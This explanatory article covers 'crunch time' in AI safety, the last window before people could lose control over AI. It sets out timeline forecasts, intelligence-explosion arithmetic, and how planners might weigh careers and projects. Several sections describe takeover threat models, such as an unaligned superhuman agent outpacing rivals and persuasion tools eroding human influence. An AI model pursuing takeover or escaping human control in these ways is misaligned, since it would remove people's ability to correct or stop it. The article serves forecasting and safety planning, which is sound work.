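# Crunch time in AI safety: dating, recognizing and preparing for the last window before control is lost

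## What crunch time means

In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, crunch time is the short period before people could lose control over AI. The name reflects a belief that an hour of safety work in those last months or years may be worth more than an hour of the same work done earlier. People who hold this belief have drawn conclusions from it about which research to do now, which jobs to take and how much money a foundation should keep in reserve.

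*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, an essay on how AI will change safety research, reports a blunt argument its author occasionally hears, that most of the relevant safety work will happen at crunch time and so most present work is marginal. The author suspects that people who say this are short of ideas, but sees some logic in the argument. If AI systems will do more and more of the research on alignment, people might do better to learn how to get safe work out of those systems than to work through the same problems by hand.

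Planning needs only a weaker claim, about marginal value, which is the difference one more unit of effort makes on top of everything already under way. Marginal value is separate from how much safety work happens in a period. Suppose AI systems at some company do the work of 100,000 researchers. Most of the safety research in history might then take place in a single year, and one more afternoon of human work might still add almost nothing. The head of the company, however, might add a great deal by moving a few thousand of those AI researchers onto safety.

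### Alignment, timelines and the intelligence explosion

Alignment means making AI systems, including successors that today's systems may help build, pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. A misaligned system of modest ability is a nuisance or a security problem, but one far more capable than people could take control of weapons or institutions and keep it. After that, people trying to reduce the risk could do little to change the outcome. This point of no return ends crunch time. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay from within the AI safety community, places it where disaster becomes likely and effectively outside that community's control. Its author thought, in early 2026, that the community had not yet lost.

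Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, ideally given as probabilities. The stated level matters as much as the year. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) before moving to the evaluation organization METR, told the 80,000 Hours podcast about a 2024 panel in New York. The moderator asked who expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything humans can. About seven of the ten panellists raised a hand, but eight then predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When Cotra asked how both could be true, they switched from the moderator's definition to a much milder one.

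*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a forecast with a firmer definition. It estimates when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Until November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, gave even odds of this happening before 2029. All of the authors now think it likely in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

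Their forecast is about automated AI research, in which AI systems do most or all of the work of building better AI systems. Automation can be partial. A company whose AI writes nearly all the code may still have to wait for people to review it and approve the next step, which limits how fast progress can go. Once AI does those jobs too, an intelligence explosion may follow, with very fast progress as each generation of AI systems improves the next.

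*Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a simple calculation by Cotra of how AI could accelerate AI research. She assumes that about a year of progress was enough for AI to double the speed of that research. At the doubled speed, the next year's worth of progress takes six months and doubles the speed again. The next doubling takes three months, and the one after that six weeks. Together, 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months add up to 12, so on paper progress becomes infinite within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive. Software would at some point reach a limit of efficiency, though she expects that limit to be very far from where AI is now.

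Even a much smaller burst of progress would leave less calendar time to deal with misalignment, job losses and misuse by authoritarian governments. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research based on interviews with AI researchers, which put the possible speedup at anywhere from twofold to twentyfold. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk to the AI company's staff, warned that the acceleration might come just as extremely dangerous abilities emerge and alignment methods that used to work stop working.

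### Uses of the term since 2014

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the title "Crunch time" to the last chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 29*, the notes of an online reading group, summarizes the argument. A discovery makes knowledge available earlier than it would otherwise have been. This matters a lot for questions about AI safety, but hardly at all for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which later people or machines will probably be better equipped to answer. Bostrom therefore favoured time-sensitive problems over timeless ones, and singled out strategic analysis and building a capable base of people and donors. In this sense crunch time has already begun, however far off the dangerous machines may be, because the argument doesn't depend on a final window of months.

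Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, did not think it was crunch time in any sense. He compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars, a problem that might be serious in hundreds of years but that nobody can work on productively today. One member of the reading group found this somewhat reasonable for technical work but objected that overpopulation on Mars would show clear signs, while the point at which safety research becomes feasible might not be obvious and might come too late to do anything.

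In 2021 Eli Tyre, writing about how alignment researchers should prepare, distinguished "crunch time", meaning this century, from "final crunch time", meaning the last months or few years. Later writers on strategy mostly mean the shorter period, but they define its boundaries differently.

Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Slowing AI*, places crunch time "shortly before critical models are deployed". A critical model is roughly one whose misalignment could be disastrous. According to the post, more powerful models would help with safety research during this time, and researchers would have a clearer idea of the systems they need to make safe. Governments and companies would be more alert. Companies could also pay the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a model safe, which they can't do before the model exists. But more people would be competing for influence, and the world might be changing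 faster and looking much crazier. Many of these differences depend on whether the people involved realize that the end is near. Stein-Perlman concludes that crunch time is, roughly, more valuable than the time before it, but that this depends on the goal, and that the size of the difference is unclear even for a particular goal.

Some technical researchers use an even narrower definition, in which the early part of crunch time runs from the day a company finishes training its first model capable of causing a catastrophe to the day it starts using that model internally.

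In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026, Cotra describes crunch time as the period in which AI is rapidly speeding up AI research. She says that by default it might last about 12 months before superintelligence that nobody can control arrives. She wants to use that time to direct AI labour, meaning research and other work done by AI systems, towards protection. The plan only works if the window lasts at least six months or so and people notice it approaching. But she also says that "crunch time isn't 100% a special thing", and that if AI can usefully help with safety earlier, people should use it earlier. She expects only that many tasks that were hard to automate before will become easier to automate then.

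Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics in Gothenburg, uses the phrase more loosely. In *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"*, he declared in November 2025 that "crunch time is now", because he had come to take timelines of years instead of decades seriously. His new blog was to cover the next five or ten years, which he expected to be rough. A few weeks earlier, Cotra had used a crunch time six years away as an example of something a foundation might plan for. The two statements are largely about different periods, although they sound contradictory.

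### A date, a condition and a value

These definitions conflate a date (crunch time is near the end), a condition (AI does much of the research on AI) and a value (extra effort counts for more than at other times). All three coincide in a common story, though each of its steps can fail. In that story, AI takes over the research, so the end is about a year away, and every hour matters more because there is so little time and the tools are so powerful.

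Suppose a company pulls well ahead of its rivals, uses its best models to build better ones, and sells the public something only slightly better than its competitors' products. Research is moving very fast and the point of no return is close, so both the date and the condition for crunch time are met. Yet an outside foundation with billions of dollars to spend on AI labour cannot buy the models that matter, and may not even know they exist. Its staff's time is worth little, though a senior employee's attention inside the company may be worth more than ever. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra guessed that the market would still be fairly open when crunch time began, with the leading companies about a month apart, and that the gaps might widen afterwards as the leader's advantage compounded. On that view, outsiders have most influence at or before the start of the window, and they reach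 their point of no return earlier than insiders do.

The same interview contains the material for several other cases in which the three come apart.

| Case | Near the end? | AI does the research? | What extra effort achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI excels at AI research and at little else | Yes | Yes | AI labour produces little safety work, so people must do it themselves |
| AI jumps to vastly superhuman ability within days or weeks | Yes | Only for a moment | Almost nothing, because nobody has time to respond |
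| Governments and companies stretch the transition from one year to ten | No | Yes | A great deal, over a long period |
| Planners stockpile vaccines and protective equipment years ahead | No | No | Possibly more than later effort, because such work has a long lead time |

By late 2026 the distinction mattered in practice. In September, Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that AI pioneers had warned the world was not ready for an intelligence explosion. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to meet the threshold, progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. From her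 reading of an outside investigation by her colleagues at METR, she judged that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

To double overall progress, researchers must work much more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power for training models and testing ideas, which AI does not increase at the same rate, and because new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Cotra estimates, with a wide margin of error, that they must work about ten times faster. Two people could therefore say that AI has sped up research at the same company twofold and tenfold, and both could be right if the first means overall progress and the second means how fast researchers work. Any definition of crunch time that relies on AI "rapidly" speeding up research needs to specify which of these it means and how large a speedup is enough.

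If Cotra is right, the condition in her 2025 definition now holds in at least one company. Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The condition also does not settle the other two matters, the date and the value of outsiders' effort. Häggström concluded within days that crunch time is "now more than ever" and that humanity must pull the emergency brakes almost immediately. That conclusion holds only if the acceleration also continues to compound and people outside the companies can still bring about a halt.

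To plan around crunch time, planners must first estimate when the window will open and close. The estimate will spread probability over several years, so they must also decide how much weight to give each year. That depends on leverage, meaning how much a given effort changes the outcome if AI arrives in that year. Recognizing that the window has opened is a separate task, and it may depend on evidence that companies keep private. Before then, planners must choose which work to do first, how much money to hold back, and which people and organizations should be ready to change course at short notice. Once the window opens, planners must decide how to use the AI labour available to them and whether to spend some of their effort on extending the window.

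## Estimating when the window opens and closes

### The closing event

*The date of AI Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues for dating the end of crunch time by when people lose their ability to reduce the risk from AI, rather than by when AI takes over. This loss of influence could come well before any AI governs the world, and perhaps years before the usual milestones, such as world output doubling within four years. People with short timelines avoid careers that take many years to pay off, since AI might have taken over by then, but work that pays off between the loss of influence and the takeover also comes too late. The essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who had made a similar point about climate change, where the effects arrive long after the time when people could have prevented them.

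Kokotajlo describes three ways of losing influence early. In one, a company has a superhuman AI agent that is still confined to the company's computers. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon build and deploy their own, and there is too little time to persuade them of the danger. The company could oppose the rivals' systems only with its own unaligned AI. The AIs might need years to take over, but it would already be too late to prevent it.

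In another scenario, no single system is very powerful. Weak and narrow AIs spread through the economy, and their abilities improve much faster than alignment methods. So much money depends on them that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow progress or keep AI out of positions of power. People who worry about the risk then wish they had done the research earlier or built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

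The remaining example requires hardly any AI ability except persuasion. Persuasion tools make public debate so tribal that ideological factions with more money and data dominate the attention of governments and AI projects, and none of them will take the risk seriously. Alternatively, the AI safety community falls apart or gets worse at seeking the truth and finding good plans. Kokotajlo adds that influence might disappear gradually over several years and that the loss may already have begun.

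One reader of the essay objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions. Suppose someone drops a 1 kg ball. Each second it gains 9.8 metres per second of speed, and so 9.8 units of momentum. When it becomes too late to keep the ball from hitting the ground depends on what is used to stop it. A net that can absorb 49 units of momentum will work for the first five seconds, and a net twice as strong will work for ten. So nobody could work out the point of no return first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

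The same critic doubted that influence over AI runs out on any particular day. In the critic's view, people lost a little of it in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't set aside his other work for alignment, and a little more when OpenAI launched. Kokotajlo replied that the definition covers only the influence that a particular "we" has now, so earlier losses don't count, and the point of no return comes when most of that remaining influence is gone. This answers the objection to the definition, but the critic's practical point still stands, because a planner who wants a date must say who "we" are and what they could do.

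The dates can be many years apart even under a single forecast. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. On that forecast, the leaders of an AI company could still decide in late 2027 to stop a training run, since the decision takes days. A law takes longer because it needs sponsors, has to pass and then has to take effect. Jurkovic thinks California could produce a law or an executive order within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic would turn to Congress or the White House only after an incident about ten times as severe as the recent attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A new research field takes far longer to build. Few people recognized the name "AI governance" about ten years ago, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners.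 At that pace, a field would need to have been founded around 2018 to be mature by early 2028.

Which option closes last depends on more than speed. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave an example in a podcast interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He wants AI companies to pause further work on algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during the intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. This is close to Kokotajlo's example of the company with imminent rivals. A company would lose the power to stop on its own on the day of the theft, possibly while it still had full control of its models, and a pause after that would also need China's agreement.

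### The opening event

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes six events that people may mean when they talk about timelines: an AI system gaining some stated ability, an effect on the physical world, the point of no return, AI taking over AI research with people no longer really involved, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. Planners who use the term "crunch time" usually date the start of the window to when AI takes over the research. According to Mowshowitz, this is not a single moment either, though it's still useful to speak of a point at which self-improvement has clearly begun in earnest.

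The AI Futures Project splits the process into stages. Its Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The superhuman AI researcher comes later, because research also involves deciding which ideas are worth testing. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress is lower than both, and by Cotra's reading the company had met it by November 2026. So one planner may hold that crunch time began in autumn 2026 while another who agrees on every fact expects it a year or more later.

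The right marker for the window's opening depends on what the planner intends to do then. A foundation that wants to buy AI labour for alignment research should wait for AI that does such research well, which may come earlier or later than AI that is good at making models more capable. Someone campaigning for a pause cares about when faster AI progress starts to shorten the time left, which can happen while people still do much of the research.

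Forecasters also have to choose between events that are easy to verify and events that matter. Ord forecasts a loosely defined event, and one reader objected that people may disagree for years about whether it has happened. Ord replied that a precise definition brings problems of its own. For example, forecasters often ask when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs. They then have to argue about the last 1%, some of which may stay with people for legal or personal reasons, although no alignment plan depends on those jobs. They also need to forecast how this milestone relates to the deadline for solving alignment. Even so, vagueness is a bigger problem for the opening of the window than for its close, because planners want to act differently once the window opens and must be able to tell when it has. Even the AI Futures Project's definitions are hard to check, because they depend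 on how a company would choose between all its staff and all its AI, a choice no company will actually face.

### How long the window might last

In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that people who fear an AI catastrophe think AI might overturn society in a year, or perhaps in five years, six months or a week, and would like to stretch this to about ten years. Those who want to accelerate AI, Cotra said, expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread and hope to cut that to 35. Cotra's own default of about 12 months is among the shorter estimates.

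For the window to last only days, someone would have to stumble on a method that takes AI from roughly its present level to a level that makes people seem like mice by comparison. The new system would also need a quick route to physical power, such as designing tiny machines that copy themselves. A window of decades fits the view of many economists that AI will meet obstacles at every step, as earlier technologies did. The richest economies have grown by about 2% a year for a century or more, and neither electricity nor computers nor the internet shows up as a jump in the figures. Critics answer that growth did speed up over the longer run, most obviously in the Industrial Revolution, and that the obstacles people name would lower peak growth but not hold it at 2%.

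Estimates of around a year mostly come from studying software alone. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines whether AI systems could keep improving AI software at an accelerating rate without more chips. It compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, using the number of human researchers as a rough measure of effort, and finds that the software has probably improved faster. If so, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months.

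A simple version of the argument shows how much depends on that comparison. Let *r* be the number of times that the efficiency of AI software doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the research those chips can do. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes three months. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and in theory an infinite series of doublings would take about ten months in total. With *r* = 1.2, the figure is 89%, and the series takes a little over two years. With *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so there is no explosion. A modest error in measuring past progress could therefore change the estimated window from ten months to decades. The calculation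 also leaves out the computing power that experiments need and the limits of software efficiency.

Even if AI research does explode, its effects elsewhere may lag. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines often dispute the step from an AI that excels at AI research to one that beats top experts at nearly everything. They think this step depends on outside factors, such as collecting data in fields where that is slow. Tadepalli finds this plausible but has not studied it closely, and notes that METR's investigation of Anthropic, which persuaded many forecasters, contains no evidence on the question. The dispute affects estimates of how long the window lasts. If the sceptics are right, the window may open in 2027 and stay open for years, with AI labour plentiful but not yet dangerous enough to end it.

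AI's need for human labour may extend the window further. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI which outperforms experts at all computer-based work could use human labour to build robots, and that within a year or two it might control enough machinery to run chip factories and gather raw materials by itself. Until then, AI needs people to keep it running. The window is longer if planners define its end as the point when AI no longer needs people, rather than when AI first outperforms them. But Kokotajlo's argument applies here too. AI that depends on human workers may already have their willing cooperation, or that of their employers, so its dependence does not guarantee that anyone can still change course.

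### Current forecasts

Most of the forecasts below date from November 2026, in the weeks after METR published its report. Christiano gave Patel odds of superintelligence, and he also gave odds of a takeover. His takeover figure for the coming year comes from *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), and his three-year figure from *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026). Kokotajlo's figure in the table and those of the AI researcher Ege Erdil come from a conversation between the two, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

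| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under |
| Jurkovic | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 |
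| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | About 10% within a year; near 50% within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
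| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Cotra | October 2025 | AI better than any human expert at every task done remotely from a computer | Probably early 2030s |
| Ord | Earlier in 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |

Lifland and colleagues, Jurkovic, and Christiano (in his figure for superintelligence) all assume that nobody deliberately slows development. A planner who expects a campaign for a pause to succeed should therefore use later dates.

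Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts are for different events. Ord's median is a decade later than Jurkovic's, but Ord is forecasting AI that is already changing the pace of science, and gave the figure before METR's report. Some forecasters did answer the same question in the same month. Lifland and colleagues call a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, while Mowshowitz, who explicitly disagrees with them, gives it a little under even odds. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's answers differ by a factor of at least two and a half. Both thought the difference was not huge, because society needs a sensible plan either way. That reasoning is right for a government deciding whether to prepare at all, but less helpful to someone choosing between a two-year project and a ten-year one.

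Cotra's entry of the early 2030s predates the events of the autumn, so it would be a mistake to quote it as her present view. In November 2026 she called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years and wrote that, read naively, it points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

The range within a single forecast can be as wide as the gap between forecasters. Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, but puts the median for full automation eleven years after that. Ord, who argues for planning over a wide range of dates, gave about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050.

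### What moved the forecasts in 2026

Kokotajlo had been moving his dates earlier since the spring. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. Eli Lifland, a colleague on the project, moved his by a similar amount.

At that time the project's model relied on time horizons, METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed the weaknesses of this method in August. Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen, and the predictions depend heavily on the answer. The forecasters settled on two other measures, AI companies' revenue and their favourite, coding uplift. An uplift of 3 means that engineers work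 three times as fast with AI as without it. The method subtracts 1 to get what AI adds, estimates how long this takes to double, and extends the trend to the level of an Automated Coder. The predicted dates moved only slightly earlier, but the forecasters felt somewhat more confident in them.

METR's report conflicted with this picture less than three months later. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI alone, which roughly matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

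Researchers also compared actual progress with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of a rapid intelligence explosion, which many readers considered extreme. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Jurkovic cites, calculated that the scenario doesn't reach the present speedup until about March 2027. Lifland and colleagues also estimated that reality was ahead of the scenario, by five months.

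They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste, roughly its judgement about which experiments are worth running, in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs.
- Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research work AI has automated gives late 2027.
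- Extending staff members' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid 2028.
- Running the full model and keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if those futures must also match a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May 2026.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods all rely on information about one company. The February date is especially unreliable because it comes from simulated futures that had a very low probability under the model, and a model that was so wrong about the present may also be wrong about what follows. The project's members tried to find out why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because of the urgency and warned of possible errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to undermine the main result.

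METR's estimate is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when they include models from other companies. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, it would account for a speedup of only about 1.3-fold, which would give forecasters much less reason to change their minds. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

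Tadepalli raises a different doubt. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain much of the acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks growth in the computing power companies use for experiments is a likely cause. The more of the acceleration this growth explains, the less AI has contributed and the weaker the feedback loop is. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with that position over the following weeks.

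Forecasters' recent record gives some reason to take the early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. Because this record covers predictions of AI abilities over a year or two, it supports forecasts of automated AI research in the near future better than forecasts of what happens after it, for which nobody has a record.

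Mowshowitz thinks many of the autumn's revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going, and anyone who believed them should have updated months earlier. Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. Kokotajlo's changing forecasts are a reason for caution about both shorter and longer timelines. The median was 2027 a few years ago, moved to 2030 by early 2026, and has now returned to 2027. A plan tied to that median would have needed rewriting twice.

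### Forecasting the point of no return itself

Almost all these forecasts predict when AI will gain a particular ability, but Kokotajlo argues that planners need the date on which influence runs out. None of the forecasters in the table has given a probability distribution for that date. Mowshowitz comes closest with a verbal estimate, calling it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the full point of no return, or in effect lose control, during 2027.

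The chance of a takeover by a given date is a lower limit on the chance that the point of no return has passed by then, because people lose their influence no later than the takeover. Christiano's numbers therefore imply at least a 10% chance of passing that point within a year, and at least about a 50% chance within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. The true figures could be much higher. In all three of Kokotajlo's examples, the outcome is settled while people still appear to be in charge, and a takeover forecast doesn't count such cases until the takeover happens.

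A more direct estimate is possible for a single intervention. Jurkovic argues that if the leading company fails to solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, then in a substantial share of cases only a pause or aggressive slowing of development within 6 to 12 months would avert catastrophe. Counting from mid-November 2026, the deadline falls between May and November 2027. This is a point of no return in the critic's sense, specifically for a pause. Someone who works on securing model weights or on getting useful alignment research out of AI systems would have to estimate a different date.

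## Turning a forecast into a planning schedule

Most planners have to choose among projects that would take anything from a few weeks to a decade, without knowing which year they are preparing for. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that most people should hold broad timelines and plan for the whole range of dates, because experts still disagree widely about when AI will transform the world and each of them is very uncertain. Ord argues against the common shortcut of treating a forecast's median as a deadline and dropping every project that would finish later.

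### Why a median makes a poor deadline

Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which had a median of 2030. Ord divided it by US presidential terms and got a 28% chance for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. A planner who worked towards 2030 would have prepared only for the next term, although Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 65% chance that AI would arrive before or after it.

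Forecasting a single year also misleads an audience. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" takes it to mean three to five, whereas Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from one year to more than 25. If the named year passes without the predicted event, people conclude that the forecast failed, and the forecaster's whole community may lose credibility.

Officials who hear the full range of dates can still misuse it by picking whichever one suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it will probably last until AI is nearly here, when only crude measures are still possible.

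For long projects, a median deadline exaggerates the danger of being late. Ord used to think there was no time to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have much effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about 20%, so the book would keep about 80% of its value. Wiblin (2026) reports a more general version of this argument in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. The risk of finishing too late might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but this loss is small if the project would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as the alternative.

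If *p* is the chance that a project comes too late to be useful, the project must be 1/(1 − *p*) times as good as work that is useful immediately. That is 1.25 times at 20%, twice at 50% and five times at 80%. Ord's argument therefore depends heavily on his figure of 20%. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts before 2028. By their estimate, a five-year project begun in December 2026 faces a larger risk in its first 13 months than Ord allowed for over all five years.

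### Hedging and betting

Ord recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because society will be least prepared if AI comes soon. Governments, academics and civil society hedge too little, but people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and begun to bet on early arrival. Ord isn't sure, because the full portfolio of work is hard to know, but he sees many more calls for work aimed at the next few years than for longer-term work.

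Such a bet can lose if the world changes before AI arrives. In 2028 the US president, the leading companies and the main techniques would probably be much the same as in early 2026. By 2035 the collapse of an investment bubble may have eliminated today's leading companies, US export controls may have pushed China into building its own strong chip industry, and high unemployment may have made the public much more supportive of regulation. Methods tailored to today's models might no longer apply. Anyone who had compromised their values to please today's executives and officials might have gained little from it, and people might no longer listen to those who had warned of imminent danger.

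One reader disagreed that the field hedges enough. The reader thought that too few people work on slowing AI down, and that researchers studying problems other than alignment almost never consider how those problems could be solved if AI comes soon.

Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments on *Broad Timelines* that most people should focus on the possibility that AI arrives early. Greenblatt agreed with Ord that the distribution should be broad but put more probability on early dates, with a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Greenblatt also thought work would make more difference if AI came early, because fewer people are working on the problem now, less will have changed by the time their work is needed, and the risk is higher. People also tend to think more clearly about events close at hand.

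Greenblatt added that work aimed at early arrival is still fairly useful, and seldom does much harm, if AI arrives later, while work aimed at later arrival is less useful if AI arrives early. For example, a team that learns to monitor today's AI agents would still have its staff and much of its knowledge in 2035, but a programme that interests school pupils in AI safety would have produced hardly any researchers by 2028.

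Another reader doubted that such work does little harm. This reader wrote that AI companies such as Anthropic argue that powerful AI could come soon and that they should be at the forefront to make it safe, and then they advance the forefront. Greenblatt's claim is most convincing for research and training, which people can redirect later, and much less convincing for irreversible steps, such as releasing a more capable model or staking a movement's credibility on a particular year.

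### Levin's weighted distribution

Levin's *Timelines to what?*, published in Multiplier, the newsletter of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, turns these considerations into a calculation. Levin proposes that planners ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than when AI will reach some level of ability. People have probably made some of those decisions already. They will make others shortly before or after someone builds an AI that could cause human extinction, and still more later if humanity survives.

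Forecasting when important decisions will be made gives different dates from forecasting when AI research will be automated. Levin starts from Greenblatt's forecast, which gives a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by March 2031. Yet Greenblatt places only 40% of the importance before 2033 and another 40% after 2036. Since nobody makes important decisions after losing control, placing that much importance after 2036 assumes a good chance that people will still have some control by then.

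Levin then multiplies each period's importance by its leverage. Effort counts three times as much if AI arrives before 2029 as it does if AI arrives in 2029–2036, and a third as much if AI arrives after 2036. Levin takes the reasons from Greenblatt, mainly that the problem is more neglected now and that planners can aim more precisely at companies, techniques and politicians they already know. Levin divides each product by their total, 103.3, to get the final weights, and calls the result a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

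| Period | Share of importance | Leverage | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

Levin gives the example of someone who could either study for a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or go straight into an entry-level policy job. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If the deadline is set at the median date, the end of 2033, the two options tie exactly, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect.

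Using only the shares of importance, the degree scores slightly higher. Someone who starts work at once is active in all three periods up to 2036 and scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. Someone who studies first misses the opening period and scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With leverage included, starting at once scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while the degree still scores 63. A 40% improvement afterwards doesn't make up for missing the two years in which work counts most.

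### How easily the answer flips

The multipliers have a weak basis. Multiplier says that they come from an internal survey Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and that Levin crudely reused the median answers to a slightly different question. Levin says they are quite possibly "totally wrong" and finds the arguments for higher and lower ratios about equally good. They summarize opinion inside one funder, and the survey predates most of the evidence that now makes early arrival look likely.

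In the example, which option scores higher depends on the multiplier for the years before 2029. If that multiplier is *m*, starting work at once scores 15*m* + 45 and the degree scores 63, so starting at once scores higher only if *m* is above 1.2.

| Leverage before 2029 | Start work at once | Take the degree | Yearly improvement the degree needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 63 | 33% |
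| 1.2 | 63 | 63 | 40% |
| 2 | 75 | 63 | 67% |
| 3 | 90 | 63 | 100% |
| 5 | 120 | 63 | 167% |

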